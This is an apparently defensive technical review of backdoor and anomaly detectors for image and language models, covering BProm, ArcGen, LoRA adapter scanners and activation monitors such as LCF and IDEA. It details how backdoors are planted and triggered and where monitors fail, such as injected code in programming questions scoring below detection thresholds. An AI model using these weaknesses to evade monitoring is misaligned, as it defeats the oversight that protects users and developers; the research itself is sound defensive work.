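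| Model and dataset | Whole pictures, chosen at random | Single-object crops |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 100% | 88.9% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 67.6% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 68.5% | 95.4% |

With Faster R-CNN, the wrong format lowered accuracy by at least 27 points, even though every picture came from the model's own dataset. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the models under test. With the wrong format, even the best threshold gave accuracy not much better than guessing.

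The balance of classes in the pictures mattered less. For YOLOv5 on PASCAL VOC, accuracy was 100% whether the researchers chose whole pictures at random or included the same number of objects from each class. DistScan counts candidates with a confidence as low as 0.0005, and these probably depend more on the model than on what is in the picture. Pictures from another dataset might therefore work if they have the right format, but the researchers did not test any.

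## Detectors calibrated on other models

Some scanners compare a suspect model with other models that the defender trains or collects. Unsuitable reference data can make those models differ from the suspect in ways unrelated to backdoors. Two clean models can also differ because of their architecture, learning rate or random seed.

### How BProm uses two kinds of reference data

BProm, Huang and colleagues' scanner in *Prompting the Unseen*, trains its comparison models on in-distribution data and queries them with a different dataset. The defender needs only the suspect model's class probabilities, not its weights.

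The method builds on visual prompting, a way to give a finished classifier a new task without changing it. To make an ImageNet classifier read handwritten digits, for example, an engineer shrinks each digit, surrounds it with a border of coloured noise and lets one of the existing classes stand for each digit. The border is the same for every picture, and the engineer adjusts it until the classifier is right as often as possible. If $f$ is the classifier, $V(x;\theta)$ is picture $x$ inside border $\theta$, and $D_T$ is the external dataset with labels $y$, the best border is

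$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_T}\ell\big(f(V(x;\theta)),\,y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the answers get worse.

Huang and colleagues expect this to work less well on a backdoored model. If a trigger can send any picture to one target class, the model's region for that class should border the regions of all the others. The classes of a clean dataset aren't arranged this way, so they are hard to map onto the model's classes. On CIFAR-10 models with a blended trigger, the adapted model's accuracy on STL-10 fell from 53% to 40% as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 5% to 20%. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model is backdoored, because it also depends on the original task. The same attack on GTSRB models gave accuracies of only 22% to 25%.

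BProm therefore uses shadow models to learn what to expect. The defender first reserves a small set of clean ID images, from 1% to 10% of the test set (100 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The defender trains ten clean shadow models on these images and ten backdoored ones on poisoned copies. To poison an image $x$, the defender picks a mask $m$, a trigger pattern $t$, a transparency $\alpha$ and a target class, then replaces the image with

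$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big)$$

and gives it the target class as its label.

Next, the defender uses the external dataset to fit a border to each shadow model and to the suspect. Gradients make this easy for the shadow models. The suspect's weights are hidden, so the defender has to find its border by trial and error. Finally, the defender sends the same $q$ external pictures to every adapted model $\tilde f$ and joins the class probabilities into one long vector,

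$$v=\big(\tilde f(x_1),\,\tilde f(x_2),\,\dots,\,\tilde f(x_q)\big).$$

A random forest, which takes a vote among 10,000 decision trees, learns to tell the vectors of clean shadow models from those of backdoored ones and then classifies the suspect model's vector.

The defender also has to know how many classes the suspect model has, since otherwise the vectors would differ in length. Training with 20 ResNet-18 shadow models took 4.8 hours on a computer with one high-end graphics card.

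### BProm's accuracy

In the main test, Huang and colleagues reserved 10% of the test set, used STL-10 as the external dataset and scanned 30 clean and 30 backdoored models for each attack. The average AUROC over eight attacks was 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on GTSRB. MM-BD, the only other model scanner in that comparison, averaged 0.838 and 0.667. The shadow models contained only one kind of backdoor, a simple patch called BadNets, so the classifier had evidently learned something that BadNets shares with the other attacks. It also worked despite large differences between the shadow models, which were trained on 1,000 images, and the suspect models, which were trained on all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

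With a smaller reserved set, BProm's shadow models still ranked the suspects correctly but put the cut-off in the wrong place, an error that AUROC does not measure. When the set was 1% of the GTSRB test set, BProm had an AUROC of 1.000 on the Blend attack, but its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of alarms that are genuine) was only 0.782. Since the ranking was perfect, all the errors must have been of one kind, so BProm must have either missed about a third of the backdoored models or flagged more than half of the clean ones.

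One of BProm's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. On CIFAR-10 models with 5% of the training data poisoned, its AUROC was only 0.607 for both Blend and a stealthier variant, Adap-Blend, although the triggers worked more than 99% of the time. The AUROC rose to 0.933 and 0.909 with 10% poisoned, and to 1.000 with 20%, which fits the theory that more poison should distort the model more. But it was also 1.000 in the main test, where the same two attacks poisoned only 0.3% of the data and should have been even harder to detect. Something else must have differed between the two tests. Huang and colleagues call the AUROC stable and don't discuss the low value. Their text and tables are also inconsistent in places. For ResNet-18 models trained on Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC is 0.899 in the text and 0.979 in the table.

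BProm also fails on all-to-all backdoors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having more control over how such a backdoor distorts the model. No single class has to border on all the others, so the signal BProm relies on may be missing.

A defender with no in-distribution data can use only a reduced version of BProm, with a single shadow model and no reserved images. This version had an F1 of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 models and 0.75 on GTSRB models. A scanner that flags every model scores 0.67 when half the models have backdoors, so the reduced version adds fairly little.

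### Swapping BProm's external dataset

STL-10 shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so it is a weak test of whether unrelated data works for CIFAR-10 models. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, which replaces STL-10 with SVHN's photographs of house numbers and keeps the in-distribution data for the shadow models. The table gives the AUROC for the seven attacks they tested with both datasets.

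| Attack | CIFAR-10 models, STL-10 | CIFAR-10 models, SVHN | GTSRB models, STL-10 | GTSRB models, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 |
| Blend | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trojan | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WaNet | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.500 |
| Dynamic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adap-Blend | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| Adap-Patch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
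| Average | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.900 |

For CIFAR-10 models, the house numbers in SVHN worked almost as well as pictures of the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the external dataset doesn't have to resemble the training data. However, the GTSRB results don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of external dataset has no significant effect. There, with SVHN, BProm's ranking was no better than chance on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern. Its F1 was 0.667, the same as a scanner that flags every model.

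Resemblance to the training data doesn't explain this failure either. House numbers look more like traffic signs than the horses and ships in STL-10 do, yet they worked worse. The STL-10 pictures are more varied, so they may draw a wider range of responses from a model and give the random forest more information, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### New classes and new architectures

An older scanner, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), uses no external images. The defender trains hundreds of shadow models, then optimises the pixel values of the queries until the models' outputs separate clean models from backdoored ones. This tunes the queries to the shadow models. In one test, *ArcGen* (2025) evaluated MNTD on suspect models with BadNets backdoors, using separate portions of the same traffic-sign dataset for the shadow models and the suspects. Despite the matched data, MNTD's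 AUROC fell from between 0.87 and 0.97 on the three architectures in the shadow pool to between 0.52 and 0.57 on three new ones.

ArcGen tries to remove the architecture's influence. It passes a model's answers to the queries through extra layers, which produce a list of features $e$, and then trains two networks on those features. One network, $B$, predicts whether the model has a backdoor. The other, $C$, tries to name the model's architecture. The queries $Q$ and the extra layers $A$ have to help the first network and frustrate the second:

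$$\min_{Q,A,B}\;\max_{C}\;\big[L_{\text{backdoor}}(B(e))-\lambda\,L_{\text{architecture}}(C(e))\big].$$

Each $L$ is a prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Another term makes features more similar across models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. On the three new architectures in the traffic-sign test, ArcGen's AUROC was 0.94, 0.84 and 0.62.

ArcGen's developers then changed the reference data too, training their shadow models on ten ImageNet classes and scanning models trained on ten different ones. The table compares the results with their earlier test, in which the classes matched. All the backdoors are BadNets, and the first three architectures were also used for the shadow models.

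| Suspect's architecture | ArcGen, same classes | ArcGen, different classes | MNTD, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (in pool) | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| ResNet18 (in pool) | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| EfficientNetB0 (in pool) | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.871 |
| SENet18 | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.760 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.939 | 0.826 | 0.569 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.810 | 0.725 | 0.676 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.796 | 0.734 | 0.671 |
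| ViT-L/32 | 0.881 | 0.808 | 0.637 |

Changing the classes hurt ArcGen more when the architecture was also new. Its average AUROC fell by 0.015 on familiar architectures but by 0.083 on new ones, with a drop of at least 0.06 on each of the five new architectures. A defender who knows the suspect model's architecture can therefore tolerate less suitable data than one who doesn't.

With different classes, MNTD averaged 0.72 over the eight architectures, while MM-BD, which needs no reference models, averaged 0.70 in the earlier test. Training shadow models gained MNTD almost nothing once the data and most of the architectures didn't match those of the models being tested. The data mismatch was also mild, because both sets of classes came from ImageNet and the pictures had the same source and format. ArcGen did not test a shadow pool trained on something like house numbers.

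A single threshold for every architecture would make matters worse. When the models of all eight architectures were ranked together, ArcGen's AUROC with different classes was 0.76, compared with an average of 0.82 within each architecture. Clean models of one architecture must often have scored as high as backdoored models of another. MNTD's AUROC across all eight was 0.63.

The choice of architectures in the pool can matter more than their number. On traffic signs, ArcGen reached an AUROC of 0.83 on EfficientNetB0 using a pool with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but 0.62 using a larger pool with ResNet18, SENet18 and a simple network. This is probably because MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 use similar building blocks.

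Results for MNTD also vary too much between papers for it to be used to compare BProm with ArcGen. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 for MNTD on CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors. The ArcGen paper reports about 0.7, even on architectures in the shadow pool.

### A pool that matches by design

Most defenders have to guess how someone else trained a model, but *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who knows. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a classifier on the authority's data, using a training recipe the authority knows. The authority trains clean and poisoned models in the same way on computers it trusts, and checks which group the company's model resembles.

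The authority is looking for semantic backdoors, which have no trigger pattern. The attacker adds natural pictures of an unrelated subject to one class of the training set, so that the model assigns such pictures to that class. A scanner that reconstructs small triggers has little to find, because nothing has to be pasted onto the image.

The authority measures the distance $d$ between two models by comparing their outputs on a set of inputs. A model $\theta$ receives the score

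$$s(\theta)=\mathrm{median}\,\{\,d(\theta,\theta_i):\theta_i\in M,\ \theta_i\neq\theta\,\},$$

where $M$ is the set of clean models in the pool. A high score means that the model is unlike the clean ones. The authority chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's $J$ on the pool, which is the TPR minus the FPR. Berta and colleagues found that the most reliable approach was to request adversarial training from the company and to measure distance on artificial inputs that lie as far as possible from clean data. With these choices, the method could often separate clean and poisoned models completely.

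The clean models in the pool differ only in their random seeds, which control the initial weights and the order of the training data. Berta and colleagues assume that an honest company's model will differ from them in the same way. If the company's software changes the model in another way, an honest model may be further from the pool's models than they are from each other. The authority also has to invent its own backdoors for the poisoned half of the pool, and the company may have used a different kind.

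The pool has fewer than 30 models, while some scanners that learn from labelled models need more than 1,000. The smaller pool saves a lot of training but weakens the guarantees the authority can give. The conformal argument applies to models as it does to emails, so with 14 clean models, no rule based only on ranks can guarantee an FPR below 1/15, or about 6.7%, and still raise alarms. Guaranteeing an FPR of 5% requires at least 19 clean models. If the two groups in the pool separate perfectly, every threshold in the gap between them gives the same $J$, so $J$ doesn't determine which one to use.

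### False alarms from a lower learning rate

Training a large pool of language models takes a lot of compute, but many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A defender can fine-tune the same base a few times on harmless data and compare the resulting weights with the suspect's. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this for small language models that answer questions about capital cities. When a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, a backdoored model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The method tries to identify a token (a word or part of a word) from that phrase without running the suspect model.

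Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let $x_k$ be the internal representation of token $k$ when it reaches that matrix, measured on the trusted base model. The size of $\Delta W x_k$ shows how strongly the difference acts on the token. Khilar averages this over the matrices in one part of a layer to get $\sigma(k)$, then compares it with the values from pairs of clean models:

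$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)} .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}(k)$ and $s_{\text{clean}}(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation over those pairs. Five clean models give ten pairs. The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning changes the same directions in every model. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tried both scores on three triggers, and the standardised score identified a correct token every time, while the raw score never did. With the method fixed in advance, the standardised score identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families.

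To use the same score as an alarm, Khilar sets the threshold at the highest $z$ found in clean models not used in the comparison. This produced no false alarms at first, when all the clean models had followed the same training recipe. In a broader test, the scanner flagged two of six clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

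A clean model can look suspicious because it was trained more gently than the reference model. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning moves a certain weight by 1.00 in the reference model and by 0.95 in another clean model. The comparison then treats a difference of 0.05 as normal. Fine-tuning a third clean model at a lower learning rate might move the same weight by only 0.25. Its difference from the reference is 0.75, fifteen times as large, even though this model has changed less than the others.

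Khilar rescales each model's changes to the typical size in clean models before taking the difference. In the example, multiplying 0.25 by four gives 1.00, which removes the discrepancy. With this correction, the scanner flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the test. Six models are too few to show that the problem is solved, since a scanner with an FPR of 39% would raise no alarm on six clean models about one time in twenty. Rescaling also corrects only differences in size. A different optimiser or a longer run might change the direction of the update, which a single factor can't correct.

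### What reference models should have in common with the suspect

The reference data mattered less than the learning rate in Khilar's tests. With six triggers, the method identified a correct token every time, whether the clean models had learned the suspect model's task or an unrelated one. Replacing ID data with OOD data therefore did not reduce how well this detector, which uses comparison models, identified triggers. The tests did not measure how often it flags clean models.

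A third set of comparisons did worse, finding a correct token for only four of the six triggers. For the other two, the method named a token from a decoy, a harmless phrase in the suspect's training data that shares a word with the trigger. Khilar calls the reference in these comparisons "prefix-aware", which suggests that it had already learned from questions with opening phrases of this kind. If it had learned to react to such phrases, subtracting it would remove part of the trigger's own signal.

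A reference can also have too little in common with the suspect. In an earlier test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared the raw scores from two references over three training runs. The token "Zen" ranked 12th, 37th and 24th out of 49,152 when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and 20th, 168th and 250th when it was the untouched base model. Because the base model was never fine-tuned, the ordinary effects of fine-tuning remain in the difference between it and the suspect, and they push the trigger down the ranking. Ideally, the reference would match the suspect in everything except the backdoor, but a defender can only approximate this.

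### A threshold from four clean adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how quickly a threshold can fail when it depends on the size of a model's weights. A LoRA adapter is a small file that modifies a language model. For each weight matrix, it stores two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the user adds their product $BA$ to the original matrix. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in $B$. Lelle's adapters turn a model into a classifier that labels prompts as benign or injection attempts. The backdoored ones label an attack as benign if it begins with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

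One of Lelle's detectors only inspects the file. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies, it calculates the average size of the change,

$$r_j=\frac{\lVert B_jA_j\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\text{rows}_j\times\text{columns}_j}},$$

and its score is the standard deviation of these 196 values. Lelle trained four clean and 30 backdoored adapters for the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and set the threshold at the highest clean score. Every backdoored adapter exceeded it. The table shows what the same threshold does elsewhere. The scores are in millionths, and the threshold is 105.2.

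| Adapters | Clean scores | Backdoored scores | Clean flagged | Backdoored flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 (calibration) | 102.4–105.2 | 106.2–111.9 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 77.5–81.3 | 82.9–85.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 125.5–128.1 | 130.4–134.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 57.8–63.2 | 57.3–64.2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 19 |

The detector fails at ranks 8 and 32 only because its calibration does not transfer across ranks. Within each rank, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, so the AUROC was 1.000. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and use a threshold calibrated on clean adapters of that rank.

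Recalibrating on new clean adapters isn't enough to make the detector reliable on the larger 7B model, where its AUROC was only 0.645. If calibrated on the four clean 7B adapters, it would still miss 11 of the 19 backdoored ones. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the score by an average of 4.6, compared with a standard deviation of 1.1 among clean adapters. On the 7B model, it raised the score by only 0.5, and the standard deviation was 2.1. Most of that variation came from the random seed. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 57.3 and 60.0 regardless of the amount of poison, and those trained with seed 42 scored between 62.3 and 64.2.

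Even the calibration result is fragile. The lowest backdoored score is only 1.0 above the highest clean score, while the four clean scores span 2.8. By the exchangeability argument, a fifth clean adapter from the same source has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Small pools also make it easy to find a statistic that works by chance. On another model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original score had an AUROC of just 0.556, but four of the 19 statistics Lelle considered perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would do this in one direction or the other 10% of the time, so Lelle would expect about two perfect results from 19 such statistics. Three of the four successful statistics are averages of $r_j$ over different groups of matrices, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

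Lelle's other detector transferred much better. It runs the adapter on attacks that begin with each of about 40 phrases and records how often each phrase makes the adapter answer "benign". The score is the highest rate minus the average rate. Lelle set the threshold at 0.025 on the 1.5B model. Without adjustment, that threshold correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters in the test. The two clean adapters scored 0.016 and 0.012, and the lowest score among the backdoored ones was 0.168. Rates are comparable across models, while the typical size of a weight change depends on the model and its training. But the 7B and Llama tests each included only one clean adapter, so they provide little evidence about the FPR.

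This detector depends on its test phrases instead. On the 1.5B model, the AUROC was 1.000 when the phrases included other references to RFCs, a series of internet standards. Without them it was about 0.92, and the detector caught between 83% and 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. The phrases that matter also vary between models. The Qwen adapters reacted to "RFC", but the Llama adapters reacted to the opening "per". Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a harmless control, but it triggered the backdoor between 85% and 90% of the time on the two Llama adapters with the strongest backdoors.

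## Language-model monitors fitted to clean prompts

Some input detectors for language models learn what is normal by running clean prompts through the protected model. One such monitor blocked nearly all triggered prompts on most of the models in its main test, where the clean prompts matched the kind of prompts being screened. Its developers report that it doesn't work on emails or programming questions when the reference data is general instructions.

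### How LCF turns clean prompts into a score

In April 2026, Min and colleagues introduced Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). A language model passes a prompt through a few dozen layers, each updating a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Min and colleagues expect these updates to be fairly regular on clean prompts and to jump when a trigger, a jailbreak or an injected instruction diverts the model.

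LCF makes its decision before the model writes anything. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt. LCF first calculates the change from each layer to the next,

$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell .$$

It then standardises every component of this change, using the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of that component over 200 clean prompts. The score for the layer is the length of the result:

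$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Some layers produce larger scores than others, so LCF standardises the layer scores too, with their own mean $\bar s_\ell$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_\ell$ over the clean prompts. This gives one number per layer, $z_\ell=(s_\ell-\bar s_\ell)/\hat\sigma_\ell$. The final score combines them in a covariance-weighted distance,

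$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top P\,(z-\bar z)},$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean over the clean prompts and $P$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix, which LCF shrinks to make it more stable. The matrix matters because some layers' scores usually rise and fall together. A prompt that raises both scores in such a pair is less unusual than one that raises one and lowers the other.

LCF leaves out each clean prompt in turn, estimates the covariance from the other 199, and scores the omitted prompt. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores, for a target FPR of 10%.

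The clean prompts affect every step after the first subtraction. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 components in each hidden state, 200 prompts determine 131,072 means and as many standard deviations. They also determine the mean and standard deviation of each layer's score, a 32-by-32 covariance matrix and the threshold. In DetectViT, by contrast, the calibration images determine only the two thresholds.

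### Results with matched prompts

Min and colleagues planted backdoors in four models. Some made the model insult the user, and others made it refuse harmless requests. They used seven kinds of trigger, from a single odd word to a change of writing style, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. Without a defence, most of the backdoors worked almost every time. The clean prompts for fitting and testing were ordinary instructions. None of the backdoors in this test had been trained to evade LCF.

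The table shows the share of triggered prompts that LCF let through. Min and colleagues leave one backdoor out of their main averages for two of the models, so the table gives those figures with and without it.

| Model | Triggered prompts let through | With the omitted backdoor | FPR (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
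| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

LCF let through about 77% of the triggered prompts for each omitted backdoor. Min and colleagues explain that these two models already misbehaved on clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts looked similar internally. If so, the reference statistics included the backdoor's effects as part of normal behaviour. A buyer would probably notice a model that insults people without any trigger, so leaving these cases out is reasonable. Still, running harmless text through a suspect model doesn't guarantee clean reference data.

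LCF also detected jailbreaks of models without backdoors. It caught 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted AI, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts with an optimised suffix. The false positive rate was 13% to 22%.

As a control, Min and colleagues tested harmful requests without a jailbreak. LCF flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues suggest that the larger model distinguishes harmful content better. But LCF measures distance from ordinary instructions, so it may have flagged these requests partly because their subjects were unusual. Qwen2.5-14B also had the highest false positive rate, at 22%. Testing harmless requests on similar subjects would help separate the two explanations.

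### Why false alarms exceeded the target

Min and colleagues attribute the high FPR to random variation in a sample of 200 prompts. With a 10% target, such variation typically moves the actual FPR by about two percentage points in either direction. But the measured rate exceeded 10% in 53 of the 56 combinations, which suggests a bias as well, although the combinations are not independent evidence because they probably share many clean prompts.

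One likely source of the excess is the leave-one-out step, which re-estimates only the covariance. Each calibration prompt still contributes to the means and standard deviations used to score it, so it looks slightly less anomalous than a new prompt would. If the 4,096 components were independent and normally distributed, a new clean prompt would score about 1% higher in every layer than the calibration prompts do, a difference of nearly one standard deviation of the layer score. Real components are correlated, which makes layer scores vary more. This shift therefore matters less, and it's unclear how much of the excess it explains.

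*SynthSentry* (2026), which looks for machine-written text in training data, had this problem more severely. When its threshold was set on the same 15 documents used to fit its score, the FPR ranged from 0% to 21.1% across types of text. With a threshold resampled from 100 separate documents, the FPR was between 4.4% and 6.7% for a target of 5%. Some of the improvement may come from having more documents, but LCF could also set its threshold on separate prompts, which would require more clean data.

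Using fewer layers is a less attractive way to reduce false positives. A version of LCF that examined only one layer had an FPR of 10.7% to 13.9%, lower than the full version on every model. But on Qwen2.5-7B it missed 14.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 0.9% for the full version, because many of the backdoors showed up most clearly in other layers.

### Email and programming questions

Min and colleagues state that LCF needs reference prompts from the domain where it will run, and that a general instruction set "does not transfer to email or code-QA" (answering programming questions). They give no figures for this failure, so it is unclear whether LCF only flagged too many harmless emails or also ranked them as more suspicious than injected ones. A new threshold would fix only the first problem.

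For the prompt injection tests, Min and colleagues therefore fitted LCF separately to each domain. They used 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each in a clean version and two versions with injected instructions. In each round they fitted the monitor to 80 clean examples and tested it on the other 20, rotating until they had tested all 100.

With this matching, LCF caught every injection that asked for something such as an answer in cipher, on all four models and in both domains. The false positive rate was between 13% and 19%. These results show that the score can detect injections when its reference data fits the task, but not how LCF would handle an assistant whose users switch between emails, code and general questions.

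Matched reference data can also make an attack harder to detect. LCF caught all injections of malicious code into emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, it caught all of them on Qwen2.5-14B but only 43% on Llama-3-8B. In one example on Llama-3-8B, a clean programming question scored 4.24, and adding malicious code lowered the score to 3.65, further below the detection threshold of 5.57. The reference questions already contained code, so more code did not make the prompt unusual.

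### How the wrong prompts can reverse a ranking

Wrong correlations between layers can make a monitor rank a harmless request above an attack, just as standard deviations from a narrow reference set did in the earlier example with features A and B.

Suppose a simpler monitor combines only two layer scores. On clean emails, both have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because longer emails raise both. On general instructions, both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the standardised layer scores and $r$ is their correlation, the monitor's final score is

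$$D=\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2-2r z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-r^2}} .$$

A long but harmless email has layer scores of 15 and 15, and an attack has 14 and 9. A monitor fitted to emails standardises the harmless email to $(1.5,\,1.5)$ and the attack to $(1,\,-1.5)$. It gives the attack the higher score because one of the attack's layer scores is above the mean and the other is below it. A monitor fitted to instructions standardises the harmless email to $(5,\,5)$ and the attack to $(4,\,-1)$, and gives the harmless email the higher score. The table shows the effect of each error separately.

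| What the monitor takes from instructions instead of emails | Harmless email | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 3.96 |
| Means only | 2.64 | 4.03 |
| Standard deviations only | 3.16 | 7.92 |
| Correlation only | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| All three | 7.07 | 4.12 |

The wrong standard deviations double both scores here, so a new threshold would fully correct that error. But the wrong correlation reverses the order of the two scores even when everything else is right, and changing the threshold could not correct that.

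If the layer scores are normally distributed, a monitor fitted to emails can catch this attack while flagging only about 0.04% of clean emails. To catch it, a monitor fitted to instructions would have to flag about a third of clean emails, however many of them the defender used to reset its threshold. With a threshold set on instructions for an FPR of 10%, it would flag about two-thirds of clean emails. The real LCF also standardises thousands of components before this stage, which creates more opportunities for such errors.

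### Other ways to define normal

Research on these monitors often uses well-matched reference data. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which includes tests on backdoored language models, uses held-out, verified clean samples as its reference set in every experiment. Such tests don't show how well a score works when the reference data are poorly matched.

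The earlier *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) deliberately tested a detector on harder questions than those it was fitted to. The models were trained to give unreliable answers when the prompt mentioned "Bob" but not when it mentioned "Alice". The detector fitted a normal distribution to internal measurements from Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Defenders may face the same mismatch, because they may be able to verify answers only to easy questions. Since both test groups were hard, difficulty alone could not produce a good AUROC. But AUROC doesn't show how many of Alice's hard questions would exceed a threshold set on her easy ones.

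*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains the appeal of this approach. Backdoor detectors typically assume that rare words or patterns in the input cause the bad behaviour, while anomaly detectors avoid assumptions about the cause. They therefore depend more on the reference data, which is their only basis for determining which differences matter.

A defender can also fit a detector to examples of attacks. *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors a model while it generates text, fits one distribution to hidden states from benign examples and another to those from malicious ones. A new kind of harmless request may then be far from both groups, rather than just abnormal compared with the benign one. The detector also depends on the choice of attack examples.

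MTK, the jailbreak detector that compares prompts with 800 benign and 800 malicious examples, shows how much that choice can matter. In each layer, it finds the $k$ benign examples nearest to the prompt and counts the malicious examples that are nearer still. If $m_j$ malicious examples come before the $j$-th benign one, the layer's value is

$$r_\ell=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j .$$

With $k=2$ and no malicious examples nearby, the value is 1.5. If three malicious examples are closer than both benign ones, it is 4.5. MTK then looks for unusual patterns in these values across layers.

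Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR each time. On Llama-3, MTK originally caught 0.2% of suffix attacks. This stayed at 0.2% when the replacements were other ordinary malicious examples, but rose to 100% when they resembled the suffix attacks. These suffix-like examples lowered the average TPR for the eleven other attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, they did not improve detection of suffix attacks and lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Ordinary replacements lowered it only to 41.7%.

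Because the thresholds were reset, these changes came from the scores. The experiment replaced malicious examples rather than clean ones, so it doesn't measure how much worse the detector does with unrelated clean data. But redrawing the whole reference set from its usual sources also changed detection of the same suffix attacks, which ranged from 0% to 100% between draws on Mistral.

Small defects in the reference data can change the ranking. On Llama-2, three badly formatted entries in the malicious set often ranked close to suffix attacks. Across 50 draws, the AUROC for suffix attacks tended to rise with the number of these entries (rank correlation 0.83).

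### Checking why an input is unusual

LCF treats an unusual prompt as a likely attack. *IDEA*, a monitor from November 2026 for agents that operate apps through their screens, adds a second stage that tests whether a backdoor is controlling the agent's action. The second stage helps because an odd app layout may make a clean screen unusual.

At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, then chooses an action such as a click. *IDEA* takes the hidden state from which the agent produces that action and measures its distance from the mean of clean steps. A second stage examines only steps that are further from that mean than 95% of clean calibration steps. About 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered ones reach this stage.

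There, IDEA replaces the instruction with up to four others, each naming a different visible element. On a clean step, the instruction controls the action, so replacing it should change the hidden state considerably. If a trigger controls the action instead, the change should be smaller. IDEA also blurs up to four regions of the screen, one at a time. If a trigger in one region controls the action, blurring that region should have an unusually large effect.

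Both effects tend to be larger on unusual steps, even clean ones, so IDEA compares them with the effects on clean steps at the same distance from the mean. Let $u$ be the number of standard deviations by which the strongest blurring effect exceeds its expected value, and let $v$ be the number by which the effect of changing the instruction falls short. The score is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\max(u,0)^2+\max(v,0)^2} .$$

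In one attack, $u$ was 1.35 and $v$ was 3.63, which gives a score of 3.87, above the threshold of 1.15. Either effect can raise an alarm even if the other is normal.

At a target FPR of 1%, IDEA detected between 89.8% and 100% of triggered steps for each of five attacks, with an actual FPR of 0.6% to 0.8%. The second stage helped most with a trigger that appeared at random positions and made the agent click on it. IDEA detected 96.2% of those steps, compared with 53.2% for distance alone. The two methods performed about equally well on a faint pattern spread over the whole screen.

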